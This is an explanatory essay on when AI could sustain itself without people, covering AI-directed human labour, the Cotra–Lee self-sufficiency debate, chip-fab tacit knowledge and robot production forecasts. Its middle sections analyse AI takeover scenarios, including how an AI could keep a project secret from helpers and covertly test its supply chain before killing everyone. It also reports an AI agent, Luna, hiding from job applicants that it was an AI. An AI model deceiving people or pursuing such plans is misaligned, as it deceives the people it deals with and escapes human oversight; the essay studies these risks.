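Willing helpers may still not know how to do the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note about how fast physical production could grow, describes a possible solution called *AI-directed human labour*. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches them and gives each one specific advice in real time. The AI also uses the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinates people at many sites by adjusting the plan as they work.

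Having people do an AI's physical work requires progress in AI but not in robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories, at a pace that depends on regulation and how well people adapt. Some of the equipment is already in use. One lab has repair workers wear sensors that record their work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*, though it uses the recordings to train robots rather than to instruct the workers.

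Forethought estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. It gets this figure by multiplying three factors, whose exact product is 12. The right-hand column below gives more cautious values, which are illustrative guesses.

| Factor | Forethought's value | Basis | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | 1.3 |
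| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken over switch to manual work | 1.5 |
| Combined | 12, rounded to 10 | | About 3 |

The value of 2 for workers is reasonable for jobs where people lose time because they don't know what to do next, such as an unfamiliar repair. It's too high for jobs that depend on strength or manual skill, which an earpiece can't supply, and for assembly lines that move at a fixed speed, where a faster worker has to wait for the next item.

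The factor of 3 for organisations is the least well supported. Top firms also tend to have newer machines, better products and better workers. Advice doesn't provide the machines, and the first factor already partly covers the better workers. But Forethought points out that AI might organise work better than any firm does today.

A rich country could double its number of manual workers, because so many people there work in offices. But output wouldn't double if the workers had to share the same tools. In a standard economic model in which labour earns 60% of income, doubling the workers and leaving everything else unchanged raises output by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Night shifts could bring the factor closer to 2, because the new workers could then use machines that would otherwise be idle.

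Forethought calls its note rough and says it is uncertain about these gains. Even the cautious threefold gain would be enormous for an economy. But an AI that is short of helpers benefits only from the first two factors, because the third is finding more people. Those two would let one person do the work of six by Forethought's values, or about two by the cautious values. Directing people might help such an AI more by widening its choice of recruits, since an obedient amateur with an earpiece could replace some of the specialists it would otherwise have to persuade.

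AI managers have been less impressive so far. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Andon Labs' agents advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers on its own. Luna hired its shop staff similarly, and didn't always mention that it was an AI because it expected that to put off good applicants. But Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened, and an employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove (Willison, 2026), and the baristas began displaying its odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

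Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best current models, so a newer agent would probably do better. Luna is also in a safer position than a hostile AI would be. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and, according to Moneywise, approves significant purchases. The baristas noticed the mistakes immediately and had no reason to do more than laugh at them.

In a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society of people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. But he doesn't think people would put up with it.

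### Why the number of people matters

If each of n helpers in a secret project independently has a probability q of realising what is going on and reporting it, the chance that none of them reports it is (1 − q)^n.

| Helpers | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

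A plan that needs ten helpers can stay secret despite some carelessness, but one that needs 10,000 almost certainly can't. The AI can lower q, the chance that any one helper talks, by telling each person less or by choosing people more carefully, though careful selection gets harder as it needs more helpers. Real helpers' decisions to talk also aren't independent. A group of committed allies may all stay quiet, while one arrest may frighten many others into talking. A single report also won't stop a project if nobody believes it.

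Larger projects also leave more evidence, even if nobody talks. A hundred errands at $25 each cost $2,500, while paying 10,000 people $30 an hour for 2,000 hours each costs $600 million a year. That money has to pass through banks and tax offices, and the workers' building site is visible from the air.

Robots that can do only part of the work could therefore make a project much easier to keep secret. If a project takes 1,000 helpers with a 1% chance each of reporting it, its chance of staying secret is 0.004%. If robots could do 90% of the work, leaving 100 helpers, the chance would rise to 37%.

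An AI that openly holds power, or whose project is legal, does not need secrecy, but the number of people it relies on still matters because they can strike, leave or demand something in return. Estimates of how many people an AI would need to keep its own chips and power stations running range from thousands to tens of millions. An AI might be able to select a few thousand people and pay them very well. Tens of millions would be the working population of a large country, and an AI could hardly rule them without the cooperation of many of them.

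## When could AI sustain itself without people?

An AI that killed everyone would have to be self-sufficient to survive afterwards. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone that is easier to forecast clearly than "artificial general intelligence". Her test is whether AI systems, with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

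A very capable AI might still be unable to sustain itself without people. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they died, the AI would have to produce robots for that job while its electricity was running out. Cotra therefore counts what companies have installed, as well as what an AI could do in principle.

### From quartz to a running chip

The *AI production stack* is everything needed to make and run AI. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, traces it from specialised quartz mines to silicon wafers, chips, data centres and power stations. People still do manual work at every stage.

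| Stage | What happens there | Work people still do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Machines dig out quartz, copper and other ores | Replacing worn drill parts, clearing blockages |
| Wafer plants | Furnaces grow crystals of purified silicon, and saws slice them into thin discs | Loading and cleaning the furnaces |
| Chip factories | Machines build circuits on the discs | Maintaining and repairing the machines |
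| Equipment makers | Suppliers make the machines that chip factories use | Assembling, installing and adjusting them |
| Data centres | Racks of chips run the AI | Putting up the buildings, laying cables and pipes, swapping failed parts |
| Power and networks | Power stations, lines and cables serve the data centres | Replacing parts, climbing poles, joining cables in crawl spaces |
| Robot factories | Workers and machines build robots | Much of the final assembly, and repairs |

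Chip factories, or *fabs*, are the most automated of these. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States explains that the most advanced fabs already run without manual work, except for maintenance and repair. The engineer compares a fab to a giant automatic oven full of waffle irons, with one person on hand to fix it every few months.

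A chip fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines. The lithography machines that print the finest circuits each weigh 180 tons and cost about $300 million, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab. An AI that had learned to run a fab would also have to learn to do the work of ASML and its suppliers before the machines wore out.

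An AI economy wouldn't have to copy all of this. Manufacturers have chosen methods that are cheap at enormous volumes, but some slower methods need simpler equipment. For example, an electron beam can draw very fine circuits without one of ASML's machines, but far too slowly for mass production. That speed might be enough for an AI that needed few chips.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines can be essential to an industry without being able to run it. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared, because no one would operate the machines. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses comparisons like this to define three thresholds for any sector of the economy.

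| Threshold | Definition | Invented example, for a sector that now produces 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something | 2 units without people |
| Parity | Removing the machines reduces output more than removing the people | 40 units without people, 30 without machines |
| Supremacy | Removing the people increases output | 105 units without people |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farming depends almost completely on machines, yet it hasn't even reached adequacy. At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important subtasks.

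AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person teamed with a chess program can compete with another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but then the person contributes nothing. Leaving the person out would win more games per dollar.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole stack needed to make AI. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that it already had. Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could barely manage it. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later and supremacy within another year, about five years from now.

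AI production would come after automated research. Cotra expects the resulting AI systems to learn new skills, including mining and operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Passing the three production thresholds would then mostly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

AI could sustain itself without people only if machines could adequately handle every essential stage of production at once. If they could run the chip fabs but couldn't repair the power lines, production without people would soon stop.

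If every stage became adequate, even very low output might keep a small AI population going. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If chips last six years, a population running on 12 million of them needs 2 million new ones a year. If output fell to 2% of that, or 40,000 a year, the population would shrink to about 240,000 chips and then hold steady, provided that the factories could run at such a low level. To meet Cotra's definition, the population would also have to be able to grow again.

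Supremacy in AI production goes far beyond this. Cotra thinks people would then be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome, from mining ore to launching a spacecraft. Every country would depend entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten (by early 2036). Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, thinks the chance is under 10% within 20 years. In their debate, Lee gave a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

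Cotra's forecast could hold even if robots are far from ready now. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at anything they can do remotely by the early 2030s. Those systems could then use human labour to build robots and other machines for themselves. She is very uncertain how hard this would be, but thinks it might take a year or two before the systems are running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials.

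Lee starts from his reporting on driverless cars and pavement robots, which spread much more slowly than he expected. He thinks humanoids aren't close to what is needed. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots are in use.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall fairly predictably as production grows, but he did not agree that reliability improves predictably. He said that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

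Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that most humanoids still go to buyers who want them for research or marketing, so the sales trend is weak evidence about when AI could sustain itself without people.

The two forecasts draw on different periods of history. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when rich economies grew by about 2% a year through electrification, television and computers, though each invention had enthusiasts who expected more. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year, partly because more people produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. If AI and robots could make more AI and robots, that feedback could start again.

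Neither history is much help in estimating how long it takes to automate a mine. But the longer history shows that 2% isn't a natural limit, and Lee's examples show that a machine can work well for years and still spread slowly.

### Hands that wear out

Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough control, while Lee also doubts that their bodies are good enough. Like Brooks, he stresses the human hand's sense of touch, and he adds that hands heal when cut. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in some respects, but they can't build anything that flies on as little energy as a bird and lands on a branch. He suspects robot hands could likewise outperform human hands in some ways but fail to match them in others.

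Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which tends to fall with experience. Otherwise, the obstacle is that nobody knows how to build one, and it is harder to predict when someone will.

Lee suggested that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were very cheap and reliable, because people could then redesign the world's machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Durability is therefore the more serious of his two objections.

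A business needs a robot to be cheaper than a worker, but an AI with no people left only needs its robots to be durable enough to do more work than it takes to maintain them. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work, and other robots spend 20 hours fixing it and making the spare parts. Repairs then take up a fifth of all robot labour, which would be too expensive for most businesses but leaves four-fifths for everything else. If each breakdown took more than 100 hours of robot labour to fix, the robots couldn't maintain themselves.

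Robots could keep an AI running even if they performed much worse than commercial buyers would accept. But they would also have to repair one another, and repair is among the least automated of the tasks involved.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people haven't recorded and often couldn't explain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

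Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge before then, because it's profitable to automate what the Taiwanese workers do. She adds that AI systems may also become good enough at learning to work out an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, doing it badly at first.

The time that experiments take in a fab weakens her second reply. The Samsung engineer writes that a batch of wafers can take months to become finished chips. Thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Some faults appear only at full production volume. Leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of trial runs to get enough working chips from each wafer. AI could analyse each run much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next run.

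If everyone had died, the AI would be doing these experiments while its chips wore out. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly mixed, half would have failed after three years. Fabs have taken one to two years with their experts, so an AI without them might just finish the experiments in time if the electricity stayed on, but not if Lee is right that it would take decades.

Her first reply is stronger, because the learning would happen while the experts were alive. *Silicon leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who refuse to cooperate, since a camera doesn't record why an expert feels something is wrong with a batch. It concludes that any superintelligence would depend on human cooperation for at least a decade. But most experts wouldn't refuse, because their employers would be paying them to help train the AI and few would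 see that as helping an enemy.

Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could soon kill everyone and survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that self-sufficient AI will arrive after ten years of deliberate automation.

An AI would also have to know that it could manage without people. AI Impacts argues that if it killed everyone before testing the whole supply chain, it would be risking its survival on skills it had never used. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would detect it lying about its goals. The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals and therefore wanting to survive. It is also weaker if companies are automating those jobs anyway, because the tests would then look like ordinary business.

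A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it doesn't work through the problem from the AI's point of view, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. One might be to use equipment that people left behind. An AI that needed only a few chips could run them from solar panels, which can last for decades, and send robots to collect spare parts from abandoned buildings. It would have years to relearn chip-making on a small scale without the power grid. This plan still needs robots that can find, remove and rewire equipment in places nobody has prepared for them, which robots can't do reliably as of late 2026. But the plan does suggest that an AI could survive with far less industry than AI depends on today.

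### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects companies to keep pairing simple machines with people. They would automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand by adding more machines and workers together. This could continue for a long time, because automating the last 1% saves very little labour.

Cotra expects specialised machines to do the easier physical tasks and broadly trained, general-purpose robots to take over the remaining ones together. She compares this to how software developed. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods made for each. Companies then trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models became able to code, converse and write essays at around the same time.

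The robots that have come closest to this can already attempt tasks they weren't trained on, with mixed success. That is some evidence for Cotra's pattern, but the last 1% consists largely of rare repairs and odd faults. There is little data on these, and mistakes can be expensive.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how strongly companies will want to automate. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, because the industry isn't a heavily regulated consumer business and its culture welcomes new technology. If a supplier was too slow, an AI company could take over its work.

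Lee asked whether people are what limits a chip fab's output. If a fab without people ran no faster, its owner would save only the salaries. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that the shortage of trained staff comes up whenever people discuss making chips in America. Cotra added that the gain would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

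There is enough money to build fabs, which, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, cost little compared with what customers already spend on AI hardware. That spending also makes salaries a trivial expense, so companies would automate to expand faster rather than to save on wages.

A Samsung engineer doubts that robots would do much to relieve even the shortage of chip-factory technicians. One forecast is that 39% of these jobs in America will be vacant by 2030, but people can be trained for entry-level work in eight to ten weeks and fully qualified in two years, and AI could improve the training. A robot that mistook one seal for a very similar one could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would want months of proof that it was more reliable than a person. A $300 million lithography machine costs about $82,000 a day over ten years, so a single repair that put it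 out of action for a day could cost as much as the robot saved by replacing a technician for a year.

The engineer estimates that an AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. At 14%, capacity doubles in a little over five years, and at 18.2% in a little over four. The engineer calls this estimate a guess. It also doesn't address whether chip production would still need people, since production could grow slowly and still become self-sufficient.

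Cotra seems right about the incentives to automate most of the stack, and Lee seems right about the last few jobs. Companies have good reasons to automate until people no longer slow them down, but much weaker reasons to replace the few workers who remain. AI could sustain itself only if someone automated those jobs too, or if it could take them over once the people were gone.

### How many people does AI need?

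Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on the work of tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted them. She would like researchers to map the whole stack, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people changes.

Lee thinks geography alone will keep the number of people needed high. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't. As an invented example, suppose the stack included 20,000 mines, factories, power stations and depots, and each needed one person on duty at all times. Each post would take 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so the stack would need 84,000 people even if robots did everything else.

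The percentage of work automated can also be a misleading measure of how close AI is to sustaining itself. If AI now needs 30 million people, automating 99% of their work leaves 300,000, and getting down to 3,000 takes 99.99%. The supply chain behind AI will grow in the meantime, and if it became ten times larger while robots took over 99% of the work, it would still need 3 million people.

These people would need food, housing and medical care, which other people mostly provide. An AI economy with no people could do without farms and hospitals, so going from a few thousand workers to none might eliminate more work than those workers did themselves.

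Cotra thinks AI takeover becomes more plausible as AI needs fewer people to sustain itself. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough.

The skills of those people also matter. A thousand fab specialists would have a lot of bargaining power, because an AI couldn't replace them quickly. If any healthy adult with a camera and an earpiece could do the work, a thousand workers would have very little. Cotra considers an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people a useful milestone in its own right, but Lee thinks sustaining one would take tens of millions.

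Lee and Cotra would also look for different warning signs. If robotics advances quickly but companies build few humanoids, Lee will conclude that people still have an essential role. If large numbers of cheap humanoids appear, even mediocre ones, he will accept that he was probably wrong. Cotra cares less about the robots' shape and would watch whether machines of any kind take over more of the stack. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated, which hasn't happened so far in 2026. Lee's main doubt, about cost and repairs, remains unresolved because companies publish so little about how their robots wear.

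### Could AI do without robots?

Everything so far assumes that an AI would copy the human economy with robots in place of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about AI, describe a different route in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Cotra summarised it for 80,000 Hours, AI rather suddenly becomes so intelligent that people are like mice or ants beside it. It could then invent nanotechnology, or tiny, precisely built machines that rapidly copy themselves.

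If that happened, the difficulties of fabs, mines and robot hands would matter much less. Living cells show that small things can copy themselves from common materials. A machine that doubled every three hours would have more than a billion copies in under four days, as long as it didn't run out of energy or materials. Counting the world's robots would then be almost no help in judging how close AI was to self-sufficiency.

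Cotra told Lee that she finds it hard to set a very low probability on AI sustaining itself through microscopic machines, though she doesn't treat this as the main route. She can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories until they produce something small, self-replicating and partly biological. In her January post, microscopic machines come near the end of a long development, after AI has gone far beyond human science. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably work something out, but thinks this could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

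The argument for expecting a delay is that developing a self-replicating machine would require physical experiments. Chip-makers have studied their processes for decades and still can't predict which wafers will have defects before making them. A self-replicating machine would be much less familiar, and its designers would have to find out how its parts behaved together in conditions that no simulation had fully captured. They would also need instruments precise enough to make the first one, some of which might not exist yet. This route would still depend on manual labor at first, since people or robots would have to build those instruments and carry out the early laboratory work.

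A much more intelligent AI could need fewer experiments, because it would learn more from each one, and it could run many at once. If the machines copied themselves within hours, each round of testing would also be short once the first machine worked. Most of the delay would therefore come before that first success, and nobody knows how long it would be. Limits on robots and laboratory equipment give some reason to expect years instead of weeks, but not enough to confidently rule this route out.

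## How fast could robot numbers grow once robots work?

If robots could do most manual work, companies could probably make a few million humanoids a year within three years, and perhaps ten million. Once robots could also build the factories, mines and power stations needed to produce more robots, their numbers might double every year or two. All these estimates start on the day the robots become good enough and don't include a forecast of when that will be.

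### How many robots do companies make now?

Humanoids are a very small part of the industry. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of 2025 production and of how fast yearly production was doubling between 2022 and 2025.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
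| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, which implies a doubling time of a little over seven months. Nobody knows the exact numbers, though. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists first-half counts from 19,100 to over 30,000, and the highest covers only Chinese companies.

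If production kept doubling every six months, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Epoch AI calls that extrapolation speculative, partly because it's much easier to triple production from 16,000 than from 10 million.

The other reason is that few buyers want a humanoid for manual work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of humanoids went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% greeted or guided customers. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. A theme park can be happy with a humanoid that dances well but handles objects badly, so its order is weak evidence of how many a factory would buy.

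TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a rival count in which "industrial and commercial applications" make up more than 70% of shipments. That category probably includes robots that greet shoppers, so the two counts may not conflict. The article also gives a forecast of 500,000 humanoids in 2030 if the market simply continues to develop.

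Four-legged robots are a better guide to growth, because people buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges. But growth can later slow, even for a useful machine. Factories were already buying robotic arms in large numbers in the 1990s, and production has mostly grown slowly since then, except for a surge in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded.

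### Wartime production as a guide

Epoch AI asks what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks at the end of 2027, creating almost unlimited demand for them. One of its two methods is to look at how production of other complicated goods responded to a sudden need. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the need arose, and the final column gives the ratio of the two.

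| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |

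Epoch AI takes a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases it considers most comparable. The drones and the rubber fall outside that range. It assumes that by late 2027 humanoid production will have reached about 200,000 a year and its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. After the shock, the yearly multiplier would be between 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 and 2.5 × 2.2 = 5.5. After three years at that rate, production would be roughly 9 to 33 million humanoids a year, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 30 million. Slower-growing products such as arms and drones could reach doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

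It isn't clear whether wartime production overstates or understates how fast robot numbers could grow. Governments could order car companies to build tanks, and robot buyers have no such power. But a machine that replaced manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have more money to spend on removing each obstacle.

### Factories and gears

Epoch AI's other method is to work out what manufacturers would need. A new factory in China takes six to nine months to build if everything goes well, but 10 to 12 is more common. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction started. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can convert an existing car plant in six to 10 months.

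A large country could manage the factory space and labor needed to make 10 million humanoids a year. Agility Robotics' factory covers 70,000 square feet, and Epoch AI guesses that at full capacity it could make about 6,000 humanoids a year, or 0.09 per square foot. At that rate, making 10 million a year would take roughly 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would have to build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would have to run them.

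Gears are the tighter limit. A motor turns fast but with little force, so most joints need a *reducer*, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. Epoch AI assumes that a fairly simple humanoid has six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Either supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other customer got any. Torque sensors and position encoders would run short at about 1.25 million humanoids, and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are far from limiting production.

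More complex hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's current Optimus has around 50 actuators per hand, and Epoch AI thinks hands this complex could triple the number of reducers in a robot. Epoch's overall estimate therefore fits robots that move boxes better than robots that repair a chip factory.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean room. Epoch AI expects output to reach at least four times its present level by 2030 without a shock, and thinks 10 to 30 times is plausible with one. Because building factories would take most of 2028, its final estimates for the end of 2030 are lower than the wartime comparison suggests.

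| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible, but harder |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

Building more than 15 million humanoids a year would require things to go unusually well. Even 10 million would add little to the physical work that billions of people do. If each worked 112 hours a week at half human speed, together they would do the work of about 14 million full-time employees.

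These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without help from a superintelligent AI. They also mostly leave out robots that build robots, which Epoch AI expects to matter only after the first few waves of production. The estimates came out in April 2026, before China announced that it would require export licences for robot joints, large legged robots and robot software from 29 December (Modern Robotics, *China's humanoid robot makers explained*, 2026). If China refused many of those licences, robot makers elsewhere would have to build up their own supply of gears.

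### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic about both numbers and prices. His *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 when companies make 10,000 a year. The price of solar power has fallen about 20% with every doubling of production. If robot costs fell at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would reduce the cost to about $10,000 (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Because a humanoid contains only a tenth as much material as a car, Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000 or $2,000.

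A $10,000 robot that worked non-stop for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price per year would roughly double that, and electricity would add three cents. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to fall by two-thirds each year and become negligible within six years.

Todd estimates how many robots could be built from the total mass of cars made each year. Companies make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if car plants could convert half of that capacity, they could make around a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Without the car plants, going from 10,000 to a billion at one doubling a year would take 17 years.

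A car plant's output by weight is a poor guide to how many robots it could make, because a kilogram of robot wrist is much harder to make than a kilogram of door panel. According to Epoch AI's parts list, a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current production. Todd acknowledges that a particular component could become the bottleneck.

The price curve is more believable. Unitree already sells a small humanoid from $4,900. But no manufacturer has published evidence that a humanoid's joints can last through three years of non-stop work, which is more than 26,000 hours. If the robot wore out after one year, the hardware would cost three times as much per hour. That would still be cheap compared with a human worker, provided the robot could do the job.

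### Forethought's two routes to a one-year doubling

If robots did all the work of making robots, the supply of workers would grow along with the factories, so each doubling would help produce the next. Production would accelerate further as robots became cheaper to make. Researchers call this an *industrial explosion*. Forethought expects it to follow a period of AI-directed human labour, and uses two methods to estimate how long the first doublings would take. Both assume the physical technology of 2025 and an unlimited supply of AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

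One way is to ask how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (Forethought prints both figures in billions, but it must mean trillions.)

doubling time ≈ capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Factories without people could run all night, and Forethought thinks this would more than offset the cost of the robots' labour. It also expects AI managers to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

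The other way to estimate growth is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot costs $100,000, works three times as many hours as a human worker, and is twice as productive per hour.

time to pay for a copy = $100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 3 × 2) ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

This doubling time is too short, because the $100,000 covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot. If companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but the robots have to double in one, the price of each robot has to cover ten times as much of that cost. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. With these corrections, the doubling time rises to one or two years. Forethought then halves it, guessing that human office work makes up half the cost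 of a robot today and that AI would do this work almost for free.

Both routes lead to about a year, but only with a generous adjustment for AI. The second also depends heavily on how good the robots are. With a robot that works 112 hours a week at half human speed, its initial figure rises from five months to 21. Forethought has less confidence in the second route, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate, on the "order of a few years".

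Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. In other industries, production has typically had to double between one and five times to halve the cost, and Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate. If halving the cost takes three doublings and the doubling time starts at 12 months, the first three doublings would take 36 months, the next three 18 and the next three 9. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years, instead of nine years at a constant rate. Forethought says it has no trustworthy cost data for robots.

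Biology gives some idea of where the acceleration might stop. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that floating duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that physics allows very fast copying, but a machine that copies itself might not be able to make everything else an industrial economy needs, and nobody knows how to build one.

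### Binder's 402 industries

Forethought's factory calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, and these would have to grow too. Binder includes them by using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

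A toy economy with two industries shows how it works. A robot in the steelworks makes 3 tonnes of steel a year. A robot in the factory builds 1.5 new robots a year, and each new robot needs 3 tonnes of steel. With 100 robots, the best arrangement is this:

| Industry | Robots working there | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 60 | 180 tonnes of steel |
| Robot factory | 40 | 60 robots, using all 180 tonnes |

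If the factory had more robots, it would run out of steel, and if the steelworks had more, some steel would go unused. Ten old robots wear out during the year, so the economy ends the year with 150 robots. The number of robots grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

Binder does the same with 402 industries, using tables for 2017. The data list the goods each industry needs, the equipment and buildings it uses, and how quickly these wear out. Binder then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest without any of them running short of inputs. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output and gave people the rest.

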